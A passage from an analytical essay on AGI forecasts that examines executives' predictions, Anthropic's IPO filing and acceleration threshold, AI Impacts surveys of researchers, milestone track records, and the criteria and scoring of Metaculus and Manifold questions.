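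The date is less exact than it looks. If the tenth edition also comes out in October, the graders will have to judge 2027 with almost three months of the year left. They will also have to decide how to grade an early arrival, since someone who accepts that AGI already exists could mark the prediction wrong on the grounds that AGI arrived before 2027.

The Hong Kong news site etnet has already filled in the gap. Its article *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* says that the report predicts, in an extremely certain tone, that AI exceeding people's broad level of intelligence will arrive in 2027. This turns two words into a confident forecast of a fairly demanding event. Lee contrasts those two words with the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel, which requires AI to outdo top experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's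 median date under that definition is 2050. Benaich might mean a much weaker kind of AGI, in which case he and the panel may not disagree at all.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public produced the opposite problem. It filed its S-1, the document that American regulators require before such a sale, on 26 October 2026. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the company as stating there that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". (She dates this to the first week of November, so the words may come from an amended version.) The threshold has a written definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic must find that both of these hold:

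- It observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold is far more precise than "AGI" because it specifies a rate, a baseline and a cause, although "plausibly" leaves room for argument and Anthropic can meet the first condition merely by expecting the acceleration. The forecast that uses it is weak because "may" and "imminently" don't specify a probability or a date. If Anthropic had not met the threshold by 2030, it could still point out that it had only said it might.

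Cotra thinks that Anthropic has probably met it already. She relies on an assessment by her employer, METR, which measures AI capabilities, though she took no part in the project. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably in large part because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, since METR redacted most of the evidence that it found most informative. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared progress with the previous year's, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The two comparisons could give different results if AI was already helping a good deal in the earlier year, or if progress had been faster at some point before then.

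Another passage in the filing may explain the disagreement. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, the company told investors that much of its evidence about this acceleration comes from "lagging indicators" and that it has a limited ability to forecast or measure the rate. Such a company could pass the threshold in August and still write in October that it might soon do so. Someone could later use the definition to establish when the threshold was passed, and find that this had already happened when the company wrote "imminently".

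One more clause would have made either forecast checkable. Benaich could have adopted the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, or any other, and kept his date. Anthropic could have given a 70% chance that it would declare the threshold met by the end of March 2027. A company selling shares has good reason not to give a date, because investors might sue if it missed it. It has much less reason to leave out risks. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page document, compared with 38 in the rocket company SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages.

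### Commercial motives and inside knowledge

Intelligibberish dismisses executives' predictions as marketing, because they attract investment and nobody holds the speaker to account. Anthropic's IPO filing gives this view some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. To an investor who accepts the plan, a warning that AI may soon dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research is also good news. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a similar tension, in that the company's value depends on spreading a technology it says could do worldwide harm.

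Self-selection could explain why company leaders give earlier dates than academics do, even without a financial motive. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who worked with Armstrong on Kurzweil's predictions, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies. The leaders could then all be sincere and still be too early on average. Sceptics' claims can be just as hard to test. One academic, Kersting, told Fortune that computers would take "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence, which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong.

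Company leaders also have access to models months before the public does. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff told METR informally that the company's internal models made them about twelve times as productive. If those models are much better than the public ones, leaders' early forecasts may reflect better information. But Amodei called the 90% forecast "absolutely true" despite his inside knowledge, and Redwood Research reports that another Anthropic employee made the same claim at a conference and was wrong. Both were describing what was already happening at their own company, which should be much easier than predicting what will happen everywhere.

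Outsiders' more cautious forecasts did no better. Todd finds that superforecasters, the public and AI researchers all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months he examined. One of the few people he credits with foreseeing AI's recent results in mathematics is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whose forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Anthropic seems to have underestimated its own sales. In early 2025 it reportedly expected up to $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, and thezvi puts its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of intelligence, but the low forecast is evidence that Anthropic does not simply exaggerate everything. Todd has some stake in this argument, since critics accused him of believing AI executives' hype when he wrote in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

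Todd's rule for correcting executives' forecasts is also harder to apply to AGI than to software. The rule turns "six months" into "six to 18", which could mean that leaders are up to a year late or that they take up to three times as long as they promise. Both readings give the same result for a six-month forecast, but for Amodei's Nobel-level models, the first moves his outer date from 2029 to 2030 and the second moves it to 2037. Todd's 18 months of evidence can't distinguish between them, because no forecast longer than 18 months could have come due in that time.

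Redwood Research's analyst worried that criticism like his would teach executives to make no specific predictions. He asked for more forecasts covering the next three to 12 months, with clear criteria, on questions such as which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it speeds up Anthropic's engineers. He also wanted people to praise company leaders who made such forecasts. He was more concerned about Anthropic's existing prediction that powerful AI would exist by early 2027. He feared that if it was going to be wrong, the company would admit this late instead of revising the date during 2026.

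## Surveys of AI researchers

Company leaders choose what to predict and how to word it, so their forecasts are hard to compare with one another or from one year to the next. AI Impacts avoids this problem by putting the same written questions to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and changed the wording very little. It also asks respondents how likely they think each outcome is, which Michie's 1972 poll did not do.

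### Who answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details it could find. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. The team then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

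The response rate has fallen from 21% to 10% over the four surveys, which could bias the results considerably if people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the bias is probably small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offers payment to encourage people without strong views to answer. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. They most often skipped the question about when machines could take over the job of AI researcher, but only 10% of the time.

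Women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than other respondents. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Correcting for the shortage of the last two groups would probably make the forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

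### From three answers to one date

Respondents first read the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which unaided machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some, chosen at random, then name the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The others estimate the probability of HLMI within each of three periods, such as ten or twenty years.

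Either way, the team has three points on a person's forecast. It fits a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution, which can rise early or late but always approaches 100%) and so gets a probability for every year. Finally it averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the forecast of n respondents is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the date that journalists report is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

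The year when researchers' average probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% can differ from the median researcher's own 50% year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2042, although only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. If the three researchers individually reach 50% in 2030, 2048 and 2090, the median researcher's date is 2048.

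Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The choice of curve matters most for late dates. For example, a respondent who gives 5%, 10% and 20% for three periods has not said when the chance will reach 50%. The analyst reads that year off the fitted curve, and a different kind of curve could put it decades earlier or later.

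Adamczewski prefers reporting a range to reporting a median, and suggests a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range falls between the 2023 survey's two 50% dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the automation of all occupations.

### Every task, or every occupation

The table gives the forecast year by which each target has a 50% chance of being met. The 2016 forecasts come from blogger Scott Alexander's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*. The later ones come from Portfolio and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

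| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation of occupations should be at least as likely by a given year as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In all four surveys, however, its estimated probability was much lower.

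AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't require any individual to be inconsistent. But it assigns the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that one group simply contained more optimists. The difference between the questions must have produced most of the gap. In her original write-up, Grace treated them as two ways of asking the same thing.

One possible reason is that the question about full automation comes at the end of a list about particular occupations, so respondents have just been thinking about what makes specific jobs hard. "Every task" may not bring any particular task to mind. The word "occupation" may also make people think about whether employers would replace everyone, although the definition requires only that machines "could be built".

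Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them with Americans in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. Many AI researchers work on narrow problems, such as teaching a robot arm to assemble a car, and may never have asked themselves when machines will do everything. AI Impacts could test the first explanation by asking some people about full automation without first showing them the list of occupations.

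Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, respondents asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance that AI could sort unfamiliar images into classes said 2020. Those asked for the chance of this by 2026 also said 50%, which puts the 50% date six years later. Asking for probabilities usually leads to later dates. AI Impacts uses both versions and combines the answers, so its published dates are a compromise between the two.

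Since wording can move the answer by half a century, neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much trust alone. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed the same. The HLMI date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, then moved twelve years earlier in about fourteen months. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a thirteen-year change.) The full-automation date moved 48 years earlier over the same period. ChatGPT's release between these two surveys is the obvious explanation, though AI Impacts had also widened the pool of people it invited.

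The HLMI date has now moved earlier three times in a row. A group that used its evidence well would be about as likely to move its date later as earlier, because its forecast would already include the progress it expected. Three moves are too few to prove anything (three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time), but they give some reason to suspect that 2042 is still too late. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the respondents had not seen the AI systems of September 2026 when they gave them.

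### What the researchers got right and wrong by 2023

Nobody can yet check a forecast of 2042, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements. In 2023, Alexander compared the median forecast dates for 32 of these, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay, with what had happened.

The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, they expected six milestones too early and six too late. Their record in his table is slightly worse, since at least seven milestones had not been reached by the median predicted date. AI had still not reached five of these, including beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. But they correctly expected AI to win at poker by 2019 and to write the history essay by 2023.

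The 2022 respondents, most of them different people, did much worse on the same list. AI reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than the respondents' median forecasts. It had reached three of the nine before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

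By 2023, nine milestones had arrived early and none late, but none could have been late yet because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. A fairer test is how often milestones arrived by dates the researchers had considered unlikely. Alexander reports that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three such surprises in total among 32 milestones, and the researchers had eight within a year. The surprises were not independent, though, because a single product, ChatGPT, was behind several of them.

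The dates suggest that many respondents were guessing. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were 2026, ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were 2027, five years away. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did.

He also found that the typical milestone's date slipped by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would not have moved if the respondents had kept to their dates, and it would have slipped by six years if they had always named the same distance into the future. The 2016 respondents may therefore have been lucky in their timing. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, their forecast will look accurate only if they happen to make it about six years before AI does the task.

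### The milestones at the end of 2026

Many of the dates forecast in 2016 are now arriving. The table gives the current status of some milestones whose outcome is fairly clear, and adds a few that nobody can judge from the wording Alexander gives.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021, early |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023, on time for the first group and early for the second |
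| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Apparently reached in 2025, early for both |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Claimed in 2026, still unsettled |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Late for the first group |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Late for the first group |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Depends on the language and the judge |
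| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Depends on "good enough" |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | Reached in 2022, if a plausible explanation will do |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, using a great deal of computing time. The best student had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the result is not quite the same as winning the competition, but the 2016 respondents' forecast of 2051 was clearly far too late.

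It can be impossible to tell whether the song milestone has been met, even though the music charts record which songs reach the Top 40. A song can be good enough and fail because nobody promotes it, or reach the charts because people are curious about a song by a machine. Requiring an AI-composed song to enter the Top 40 would be easy to check, but it would test marketing as well as composition.

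Alexander's judges accepted that AI had reached the milestone of explaining game moves, because ChatGPT can give a fluent account of why a program made a move. It is much harder to establish whether that account describes what happened inside the program, so a stricter judge could say that AI has still not reached the milestone.

A single grader can be inconsistent when the definitions are loose. Alexander marks the transcription of accented speech as reached in 2022 when grading the 2016 survey, but as not yet reached when grading the 2022 survey. He does the same with building a 3D model from a video. One entry in each pair must be wrong, but it is hard to say which without knowing how accurate the transcript or model has to be.

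### Mathematics

The mathematics forecasts changed more than any others on Alexander's list. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take fifty years to prove theorems good enough for top journals, while those surveyed in 2022 expected it to take fifteen. AI may have reached that standard four years after the second survey.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with a collection of manuscripts (*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The unreleased model that wrote the papers was also behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations,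 which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) already writes as if AI had solved Millennium Problems. He recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have agreed that this would be the time to panic. He complains that whenever AI does something like this, people say they never doubted it and name a new feat that would really impress them. A written, dated milestone is a good defence against this, because nobody can change it afterwards.

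But Aaronson was giving his opinion of the news, not checking the proofs, which will take time. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true if the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. Someone has to read the formal statement to confirm that it does. Lean also can't determine whether a result is interesting enough for a top journal, whose referees often take a year or more. The Clay Institute requires publication and then a wait of at least two years, so it can't award a prize for a 2026 result before late 2028.

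AI Impacts' full wording is stricter than Alexander's summary. It requires a system that routinely proves such theorems without help and also chooses which ones to prove. A strict grader could still judge the milestone unmet if only a handful of the 722 papers turn out to be good enough, or if OpenAI's staff chose the problems. If most of the papers are good enough and the model worked alone, the 2022 respondents' forecast was eleven years too late and the 2016 respondents' forecast was forty years too late.

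Other experts were also unsure about mathematics as recently as 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is easier than solving one alone. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel put the chance at about 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

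### From milestones to HLMI

HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the last task machines learn to do. Even if researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, their forecasts for HLMI may not be. If machines could prove any theorem in 2026 but could not do a plumber's work until 2045, HLMI would arrive in 2045 at the earliest.

The mathematics results would be much stronger evidence about HLMI if the same abilities let AI systems do the research that robotics still needs, because progress on the fastest-advancing tasks would then speed up progress on the slowest. This is plausible, since much of robot design is done at a computer. But robots also have to be built and tested in the physical world, and we cannot learn from the surveys or a collection of proofs how long that will take.

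The late milestones are no better as a guide. Angry Birds may have remained unsolved for so long partly because few people with large budgets care about it, whereas companies are spending heavily on automating paid work. Putting a date on HLMI also requires knowing which task machines will master last, and the 2022 respondents probably can't identify it, since they were so poor at ranking the milestones by difficulty.

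We have better evidence about the direction of the researchers' errors. The 2022 respondents underestimated how fast AI would progress, as did the AI experts in Todd's comparison, though superforecasters underestimated it by more. So I think 2042 is more likely to be too late than too early, but this evidence doesn't justify replacing it with any particular year.

Grace says the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that this doesn't show whether the group's combined forecast is accurate. The first test of that forecast will come at the end of 2027, because the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then. If it has not arrived, their log score will be −0.11, barely worse than the −0.01 for a 1% forecast.

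## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Unlike AI Impacts' surveys, the forecasting website Metaculus lets anybody predict when general AI will arrive, and they can change their prediction the next day. About 1,800 people have forecast the arrival of "weakly general" AI, and about 1,900 have answered a harder question about general AI. In a copy of Metaculus archived on 26 October 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the first question and 8 November 2030 for the second.

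Both questions have written resolution criteria that rely on particular examinations, a video game, a contest that no longer runs and a model car. Forecasters therefore have to predict both when AI will be capable enough and whether anybody will run the tests.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, including the chance that the event comes after the last date on the scale. In a 2023 review of its own accuracy, Metaculus describes two ways of combining these forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records, then moves the result towards certainty to correct for common biases. The AGI dates people quote usually come from the Community Prediction.

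Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so roughly √n new ones can noticeably move the median of a question with n forecasters. For 1,800 forecasters, that is about 42. A few dozen newcomers, or old users who return on the same day, can therefore shift a date that seems to represent 1,800 people.

### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. It resolves when a single system can do all of the following:

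- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
- match the 75th percentile of human students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

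In a Winograd schema such as "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", readers know that "it" is the piano. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports the view of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that OpenAI's GPT-3 had already passed this test. That is generous, since by OpenAI's own measurements GPT-3 scored below 80% on Winogrande, the test set that Metaculus names as an example, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Today's best models would very probably exceed 90%, but their makers have little reason to publish a score on such an old test. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes this as a general problem, because progress is hard to track over long periods when researchers abandon easier test sets for harder ones.

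Few people would doubt that a leading model can do SAT mathematics, now that mathematicians are arguing about whether AI has proved theorems worthy of top journals. The limit on training data is harder to satisfy, because a model trained on much of the web probably had more than ten SAT exams in its data. On a strict reading, a system could fail this condition however good it is at mathematics, and outsiders could not check, because AI companies don't publish everything they train on. Forecasters also have to guess whether the judge will ignore the limit, as a sensible judge might.

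Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Specialised programs have mastered it, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. Mollick thinks the only test not yet passed is an Atari game from 1984, presumably this one. No general system seems to have explored all 24 rooms within the time limit in a public demonstration. A modern model may also have read descriptions of every room during training, and the criteria don't make clear whether it would then be learning the game "from the screen".

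*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) takes a different view of what remains. It argues that the Turing test is the hardest condition because it is the only adversarial one, meaning that somebody is trying to make the system fail. The Loebner contest offered its silver prize to a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. No program ever won it, and the contest last ran in 2019, so nobody can settle the matter by entering it now. Metaculus's administrators have consulted the contest's old transcripts for guidance on how demanding the test should be.

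A judge in such a test can easily identify the machine by asking for something that AI companies train their models to refuse, since the model would probably refuse politely in the standard wording. A company could train a model not to do this, and to type slowly, make mistakes and admit ignorance, but it would be spending money to make its product worse for customers. The technology needed to pass the test might therefore exist for years without anyone using it to build a machine that passes.

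### One system or several

A single "unified" system must have all four abilities. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market, copies the harder Metaculus question, including its explanation of "unified". The system should be able to explain its answers or report its progress on a physical task, and it must not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one test. The easier question has a similar rule.

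This rule made sense in 2020, when a programmer could have joined an Atari-playing program to a language model and called the result general. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that writes and trains its own Atari program when someone asks it to play. This is impressive, but the program that plays the game is arguably a separate system.

A system that isn't very general could also satisfy the rule. Someone could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. The same network would handle all of them, so it would count as unified even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else. The question could therefore stay open after most people think AGI exists, or resolve because of a system that hardly anyone would call AGI. In older versions, Metaculus called anything that met the four conditions "an artificial general intelligence".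 It later changed this to "AI system", which is a safer name.

### The harder question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020. Its tests are ones that at least some humans can pass, whereas a typical college-educated person should find the weaker question's tests easy. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves the conditions as they stood in February 2026:

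- The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio.
- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination covering many academic fields.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer.

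An earlier version, which Manifold copied, also required at least 75% in every subject of the multiple-choice examination. Metaculus had dropped that requirement by February 2026. This change made the target slightly easier, so forecasts made before and after it are for slightly different events.

Under the rules in Manifold's copy, the question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Some of these rules leave a lot to judgement. For example, executives have made confident statements about their companies' AI before, and somebody would have to decide which ones were credible.

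The model car condition may matter more than the others. A system that could do all office work but could not control a robot would transform the economy without resolving the question. Some traders worry instead that the question will resolve on a system that falls short of AGI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they put a 76% chance on the market's creator not feeling comfortable calling the system that resolves the question AGI. That market has very little play money at stake, and its outcome depends on one person's opinion.

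Metaculus users don't seem to equate AGI with transformative AI. On a related question, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for the world's annual economic growth five years after AGI, with the middle half of the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. Growth of 7.4% would be extraordinary, but far short of the tenfold acceleration that some definitions of transformative AI require.

### How the dates have moved

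The table below gives the median forecast for the arrival date, followed by the quartiles in brackets where available. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by the first bracketed date and a 75% chance by the second. The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
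|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Late 2024 | October 2027 (December 2025 to March 2032) | July 2032 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | |
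| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The last two rows conflict only if both describe the same moment. Going by the dates of the copies, the current median for weakly general AI is September 2027, almost a year earlier than July's. Those dates may be unreliable, because archives sometimes keep old text under a new date. The "late 2024" row comes from such a copy of Metaculus. It is older than the December text, since it had 1,523 forecasters and the December text had 1,554. The October 2026 copy is odd in another way, because its lower quartile, 23 September, had already passed when the archive stored it.

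That could mean the text was a few months old. It could also mean that many forecasters think an existing system already qualifies. The harder question's official date is when the successful system was first publicly described, even if judges approve it much later. If Metaculus treats the easier question the same way, a forecaster in October could reasonably think September had a good chance of being the official date. Other forecasters may not have returned to update their forecasts. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), a narrower question about MMLU, was still open in late August 2025, when its median was 18 August. By November its median was January 2026, but its lower quartile was still in 2024.

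From December 2024 to July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI slipped from December 2026 to August 2028. The date moved about as fast as time passed, staying 20 to 25 months away. As with the old "twenty years" predictions, this doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were careless. A forecaster whose median wait was always two years would have given a 58% chance of no arrival in those 19 months.

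### Why a median moves

The median date can move because of news about AI, because different people are forecasting, or because forecasters reinterpret the criteria. The figures alone rarely show which. In late 2024, for example, the weak question's median moved ten months earlier while 31 people joined. The square-root rule suggests that about 39 new forecasts were enough to move it noticeably. The newcomers could have caused much of the change, but so could a similar number of existing users who updated their forecasts after seeing new results.

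The median forecast for the harder question shifted more than three years later between February and October 2025. News about AI probably doesn't explain the shift, because Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over a period that began that spring. About 300 forecasters joined in those eight months, enough to change the median. Forecasters may also have read the criteria more closely and noticed the model car requirement, or thought about how hard it is to pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning.

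Nobody knows how many forecasters have read the full resolution criteria. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that might affect a forecast, and in October 2025 a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna was the second most popular factor for the question on weakly general AI.

The forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. In October 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding that to the median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, these medians put superintelligence before a machine that can hold a conversation, answer examination questions and assemble a model car. The comparison is rough, because medians from separate questions don't add up exactly and different people answered the two questions. A superintelligent system might also lack the robot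 body needed to assemble the car. Still, anyone who quotes the 2030 median for general AI as Metaculus's forecast of "AGI" should know that many of the site's users may expect something more powerful by then.

Some of the older forecasts for weakly general AI can already be partly scored. If no existing system is later found to qualify, the July 2023 forecast has a log score of −0.69 or worse, because its median date has passed. The early 2020 forecast scores between −0.69 and 0, so it is ahead, although its median was about 25 years later. If a system meets the criteria in 2027, the 2023 forecast will probably end up with the better score.

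### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Resolved questions give some evidence of how well the site's users forecast AI. In the 2023 review, Metaculus scored the forecasts for 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions whose answers were dates or other quantities. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

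The review was partly a reply to a critic who had found a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions and called it close to chance. Metaculus objected that even an ideal forecaster scores badly on very uncertain questions, with an expected score of 0.21 for an event that has a 30% chance. Its staff also ran a simulation that assumed the community's average forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and found that luck alone would have produced a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

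This is good evidence that the forecasts aren't random guesses, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to plan around. Across all topics, the community's average on the site's track-record page was 0.126. Its AI forecasts were also worse at longer range. For 13 AI questions with forecasts at least a year before the answer, the community scored 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same questions, which suggests that giving good forecasters more weight helps. However, 13 questions are very few, and only one of them had forecasts from three years ahead.

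For dates and quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. For a date, this is the Brier score for "it will happen by then", averaged over every possible deadline in the question's range. Suppose the range is 2025 to 2035, a forecaster is certain that something will happen at the start of 2030, and it happens at the start of 2028. She is completely wrong about every deadline between those two dates and right about the rest, so she scores 0.2. A forecaster who spread her probability evenly over the ten years would have scored better, at 0.12.

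The community scored 0.096 on the 88 questions, clearly better than the 0.172 for an even spread (lower is better). But an even spread is a weak baseline. On the question about weakly general AI, which runs from 2020 to 2200, it would put the median in 2110. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103 on the same 88 questions, slightly worse than the community. One of the reviewers explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by moving the community's forecasts further towards certainty.

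Metaculus was grading itself, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data. The staff also conceded that their AI questions ranged from laws to company funding, so a good record on them doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI. The same limit applies to the AI systems that now compete on the site. One won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but the questions resolved within the season.

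### A market with a looser rule

One way to avoid arguments about Atari games is to let people decide whether a system is general. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* started from the Metaculus question, whose median forecast at the time was 18 October 2025, but it was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed, looking back, that weak AGI had arrived.

In March 2025 its traders gave this a 29% chance. The Metaculus quartiles from December 2024 imply about 31% for the same deadline under the strict criteria, and those from July 2025 imply about 25%. The looser rule seems to have barely changed the forecast. Perhaps traders thought experts would apply the strict conditions anyway. One trader bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

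Another user wanted to bet but rejected the rule because they considered industry experts biased. The rule also doesn't specify how many experts have to agree. The minority in the Cybernews poll who said that AGI already existed would be enough if the rule required only a few respected experts, but not if it required a majority.

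## Two opposed forecasts of transformative AI built from models

Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to give reasons, so when their median forecast moves by three years, outsiders can only guess why. A forecaster who publishes a model has to write the reasons down as numbers, and other people can check some of those numbers long before the event. Two forecasts made this way are nearly opposite. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI about an even chance of arriving by 2050. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave "transformative AGI" a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043.

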